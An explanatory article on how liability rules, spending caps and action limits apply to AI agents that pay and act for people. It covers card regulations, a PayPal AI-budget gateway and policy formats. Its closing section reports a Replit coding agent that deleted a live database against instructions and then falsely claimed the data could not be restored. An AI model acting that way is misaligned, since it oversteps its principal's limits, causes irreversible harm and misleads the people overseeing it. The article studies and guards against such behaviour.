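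A mandate can also serve as evidence after a bad purchase. Sataua reports that Mastercard keeps a record called Verifiable Intent, which shows who authorised the agent and what it was allowed to buy. When *Fortune* asked who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside those limits, Mastercard cited the record but didn't say who would pay. Goodwin notes that a platform may face a claim from a customer whose agent exceeded its authority, even if the platform followed the network's rules.

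## Reversal rights and actions that have no price

A $500 cap may be tolerable if the principal can get most of the money back, but far too high if they can get none of it back. Spending caps work only because dollars can be added up. Agents also send emails, make contract offers, change code and delete files, and those actions have no common unit.

### What a cardholder owes after a theft

A US credit cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, according to *Comment for 1026.12*, an official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. If a thief orders online using only the details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing. The cardholder therefore loses about the same whether the thief spends $500 or $5,000, so a velocity limit mainly protects the issuer and the merchant. A business that gives cards to ten or more employees can agree to accept more liability.

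eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets deadlines for reporting a stolen debit card. A customer who reports the theft within two business days of discovering it owes at most $50. After that, the maximum is $500. Suppose a thief takes $300 during those two days and another $200 before the customer calls. If the bank shows that a call within the two days would have prevented the later payments, the customer can owe $250, which is $50 for the first two days plus the full $200 taken later.

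The $500 maximum also has an exception. A customer has 60 days from when the bank sends a statement to report a fraudulent payment that appears on it. A customer who misses that deadline can owe everything the thief takes between the end of the 60 days and the report, if the bank shows that a report in time would have prevented it. A principal who leaves bank statements to an agent could miss that deadline. Carelessness alone, such as writing the PIN on the card (the CFPB's example), doesn't raise the limits.

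In the UK, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* limit a customer's liability for unauthorised payments with a lost or stolen card to £35. The customer owes nothing for most online purchases, for payments made after reporting the loss, or where the bank skipped a required identity check. A customer who acts fraudulently loses all of this protection. One who is grossly negligent with the card or its security details loses the £35 limit but keeps those three exemptions. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. The Consumer Credit Act 1974 covers UK credit cards separately, but its limit is also £35. Better Regulation's *Schedule 8, Part 1 Amendments to primary legislation* shows that the 2017 regulations reduced that limit from £50.

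### When the agent had permission to pay

These rules protect people against payments they didn't authorise. An agent that makes a mistake usually did have permission to pay.

Suppose a principal gives an agent a debit card to buy one $80 printer, and the agent buys ten. If a thief had bought them, a US customer who reported the theft promptly would owe $50. But under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The CFPB interprets the credit card rules the same way. If the debit card rule also applies to agents, the principal owes $800.

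Goodwin considers this largely settled, and argues that a user who hands over credentials is responsible whether the recipient is a human or an AI. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a US trade group, says it is uncertain how the existing rules apply to agents. One reason for doubt is that the definition of an unauthorised transfer, which Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E* quotes, refers to a transfer by "a person other than the consumer", and software may not be a person. That probably wouldn't help the consumer, because the obvious alternative is that the consumer made the payment using software.

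How a criminal exploits an agent could also matter. If the criminal tricks the agent into revealing the card number and uses it to buy things, the payments are unauthorised, because the criminal obtained the number by fraud. But if the criminal tricks the agent into making the payment, the bank can argue that an authorised user made it.

A credit cardholder can also dispute goods that never arrived or weren't what the seller promised. According to Goodwin, the merchant usually bears the loss when such a dispute succeeds. But a shop that delivers the ten printers an agent ordered has done nothing wrong. Under the CFPB's interpretation, the cardholder's claim against the issuer can't exceed what is still unpaid on the disputed purchase, so an agent that promptly pays the card bill can eliminate the claim. The cardholder can still use the separate process for billing errors if the problem qualifies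 as one.

Businesses have less protection when they pay by bank transfer. Goodwin explains that if a US bank follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, a commercial payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

The UK position is less settled. *Rights and Obligations in Relation to the Provision of Payment Services*, a part of the 2017 regulations, allows a customer to consent to a single payment or to a series. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that someone who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month hasn't specifically authorised any one purchase, which makes it hard to say what "unauthorised" means. If the agent spends £130, the last £30 is probably outside the customer's consent. If it spends £90 on the wrong things, the bank can argue that the customer agreed to the whole series. A limit may therefore help define what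 the customer authorised, as well as stopping payments above it.

The government's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, which closed on 6 October 2026, asked whether the UK's rules on consent and liability need to change for agents. The law firm Ashfords writes in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) that people won't trust agents if they bear the cost of every payment the system technically permitted, but providers may not be able to afford to cover every outcome a user didn't expect. Refunding every mistake would also invite false claims. Suresh warns merchants in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* about shoppers who regret a purchase and blame the agent.

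American Express announced in April 2026 that it would "in the future" protect eligible customers from charges caused by agent error. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits this protection to US credit cards and registered agents. The company must have received a record of what the customer asked for, the purchase must differ from that record, and the customer must first try to return the goods. A customer whose agent was told to buy one printer and bought ten would seem to qualify, but a customer whose agent was told to "reorder office supplies" and picked an expensive brand might not. Precise instructions could therefore make a refund more likely.

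Other card networks have not yet done the same. According to Chargeflow (2026), which sells dispute-handling software, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 added duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules for agents' purchases.

### A lower cap when the money can't come back

Gong describes how software pays through x402 before delivery, using stablecoins. These are digital currencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Paying in advance suits a seller that has never dealt with the agent, because the seller doesn't have to extend credit or worry about a chargeback months later.

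The buyer takes the risk instead. Once the blockchain has confirmed the transfer, normally no issuer can take the money back. If the data is worthless, the buyer has to persuade the seller to send a new payment back.

A principal can allow for this when choosing a cap. Let L be the largest loss the principal can bear and *r* the share of misspent money they expect to recover. Leaving aside counter lag and charges that grow after approval, the most the agent should be able to spend before someone stops it is:

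C = L / (1 − *r*)

For a principal who can bear a loss of $200:

| Share recovered | Highest tolerable cap |
|---|---|
| 90% | $2,000 |
| 75% | $800 |
| 50% | $400 |
| None | $200 |

A limit that renews has to be lower still, because the agent may use several allowances before anyone notices.

However, *r* depends on what went wrong. Suppose the principal expects to recover 95% of stolen money but only 20% of what the agent wastes by mistake. The tolerable cap is then $4,000 for theft and $250 for mistakes. Nobody knows in advance which will happen, so the principal should use $250. A cap based on the usual protection for stolen cards could be sixteen times too high.

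Whether a purchase can be reversed depends partly on what the agent buys. It can return a pair of shoes, but not a database answer it has already read. Refunds also take time. A company with $3,000 in the bank and rent due on Friday can't afford to lose $2,000 on Wednesday, even if 90% of it comes back next month.

Small purchases can partly replace the right to a refund. If an agent wants 1,000 records for $20 through x402, it can buy 50 for $1, check them and then buy the next 50. A dishonest seller gets $1 instead of $20. This works only if the agent can recognise bad data and the seller offers small batches.

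### PayPal's spending windows for AI models

Running an AI model costs money, so payment-style limits are easy to apply to it. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at PayPal that connects more than 12,000 developers to over 100 models. For each request, the gateway multiplies the number of tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes) by the model's price and adds the result to the user's daily, weekly and monthly totals.

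A typical rule sends a warning email when the user reaches 90% of an allowance, such as $900 of $1,000 a month, then sends a second email and imposes a block at 100%. The gateway checks at every request whether the block still applies, so the block clears automatically when the new month begins.

A rule can also pause a user for a set number of hours. The pause ends automatically and happens only once per window, so that a user who returns later isn't stopped again. For example, a rule might impose a two-hour pause on anyone who spends $100 in a day. After the pause, the user can spend another $400 that day unless a different rule blocks it. The pause gives people time to notice a runaway program, but it doesn't cap the loss.

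A block can apply to one group of models, so a developer who has used up the budget for the most expensive models can keep using cheaper ones. New rules count spending from earlier in the window. If an administrator introduces a $500 monthly cap on the 20th, anyone who has already spent $600 that month can lose access immediately. PayPal therefore tries new rules in a mode that blocks no one but records what the rules would have done. Sasidharan and colleagues give no figures for how much the budgets have saved or how often they have interrupted useful work.

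The gateway checks the budget before a request and records the cost after the response, so simultaneous requests could probably overshoot the limit, as simultaneous card payments can.

A more basic weakness is that the cost of a request is almost no guide to its consequences. An agent might spend $40 summarising a thousand documents and two cents deciding to delete a customer database. Measured by cost, the summaries are 2,000 times as significant. PayPal uses a separate platform to control which tools its AI systems can reach, and the gateway team is working on extending its own controls to tool use and autonomous agents.

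### Three ways to limit actions without a price

Suppose an agent handles routine work for a small software company. On a busy day it tries to send 60 emails, make five code changes, send three contract offers and delete one database.

The company could give each type of action its own daily limit, such as 100 emails, ten code changes, five offers and one deletion. These limits are easy to understand and would stop an agent from emailing every customer twice. But they would allow everything on that day's list, and they would let the agent reach all four limits in one day, even if the company would never want that much activity.

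Risk points put all the actions on one scale. The company might count an email as one point, a code change as ten, an offer as 20 and a deletion as 50, with a budget of 200 points a day. The emails, code changes and offers use 170 points, so if the deletion comes last, the software refuses it. But if the agent deletes the database first, the software allows the deletion and refuses the last 20 emails instead. The points also imply that 50 emails do as much harm as one deleted database, and somebody has to make up that ratio. A company could adjust the numbers after seeing which actions caused trouble, but serious accidents are too rare to provide much data.

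The third option is to limit how many actions can be waiting for review. The agent might be allowed three unreviewed code changes at a time, after which it has to wait until a person checks one. If at most K actions can be waiting and each review takes R hours from start to finish, the agent can average no more than K/R actions an hour. With three code changes and two-hour reviews, that is 12 in an eight-hour day, which is plenty for this agent.

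The advantage of limiting unreviewed changes is clearest when nobody is at work. From 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, a limit of ten code changes a day that resets at midnight allows up to 40, while a limit of three unreviewed changes allows only three until someone reviews them. However, the second limit also stops honest work, and a reviewer with a long queue may start approving changes without reading them.

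Reviewing an action afterwards helps only if someone can undo it. A programmer can reverse most code changes, but nobody can unsend an email that a customer has read. Someone has to review an irreversible action before it happens, or the software has to leave time to cancel it. The software could hold emails for ten minutes before sending them, or move deleted files to a folder that it empties after 30 days.

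Part of the risk of a contract offer can be measured in money. If the agent offers to buy the same $5,000 batch of laptops from three suppliers and all three accept, the company may owe $15,000. The software can reserve $5,000 for each offer until the supplier declines it or it expires. This limits what the company can owe, but it doesn't account for terms such as a promise to buy only from that supplier.

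| Method | Rule | What happens to the day's work |
|---|---|---|
| Count by type | 100 emails, ten code changes, five offers and one deletion a day | All of it goes through |
| Risk points | 200 points a day | The deletion goes through if it comes early enough |
| Limit on unreviewed actions | Three code changes and two offers at a time, and no deletion without approval | The third offer and the fourth code change wait for a review, and the deletion waits for approval |

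Counts work well for emails, where the main danger is volume. Limits on unreviewed actions suit code changes, because people have time to review the changes and can reverse them. Points are the weakest of the three on their own, but they could help a company notice an unusually busy day.

### One deletion is enough

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He reported that the agent deleted his live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to make any changes. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

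A rate limit wouldn't have prevented this, because a single deletion did the damage and any limit above zero allows one. A $500 spending cap blocks a $50,000 payment because it counts dollars, but a cap on the number of deletions counts an empty test file and a company's entire customer database as one each.

A limit on the number of records deleted, rather than the number of commands, would have helped. A limit of 50 records a day would have blocked a command to delete more than a thousand, but the agent could still have deleted the 50 most important ones.

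For severe acts, it is safer to decide in advance what the agent may do and where. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable format for these decisions. Each rule specifies an action, what it affects and any conditions, and whether the action is allowed, denied or referred to a person. A company could let its agent delete records from a test database, require approval before it deletes customer records, and ban it from touching backups. An exception needs a named approver, a reason and an expiry date. The card is meant to stay with the agent as instructions on what it must not do, but instructions did not stop Lemkin's agent. Separate software therefore has to enforce the rules, which the format allows for.

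After the incident, Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases. An agent that can reach only a development copy can delete all of it without losing any customer records. Backups make deletions reversible, roughly as refunds do for payments, provided the agent can't delete the backups too. The principal should test restoring a backup before relying on it, and shouldn't rely on the agent's claims about whether the restore will work.
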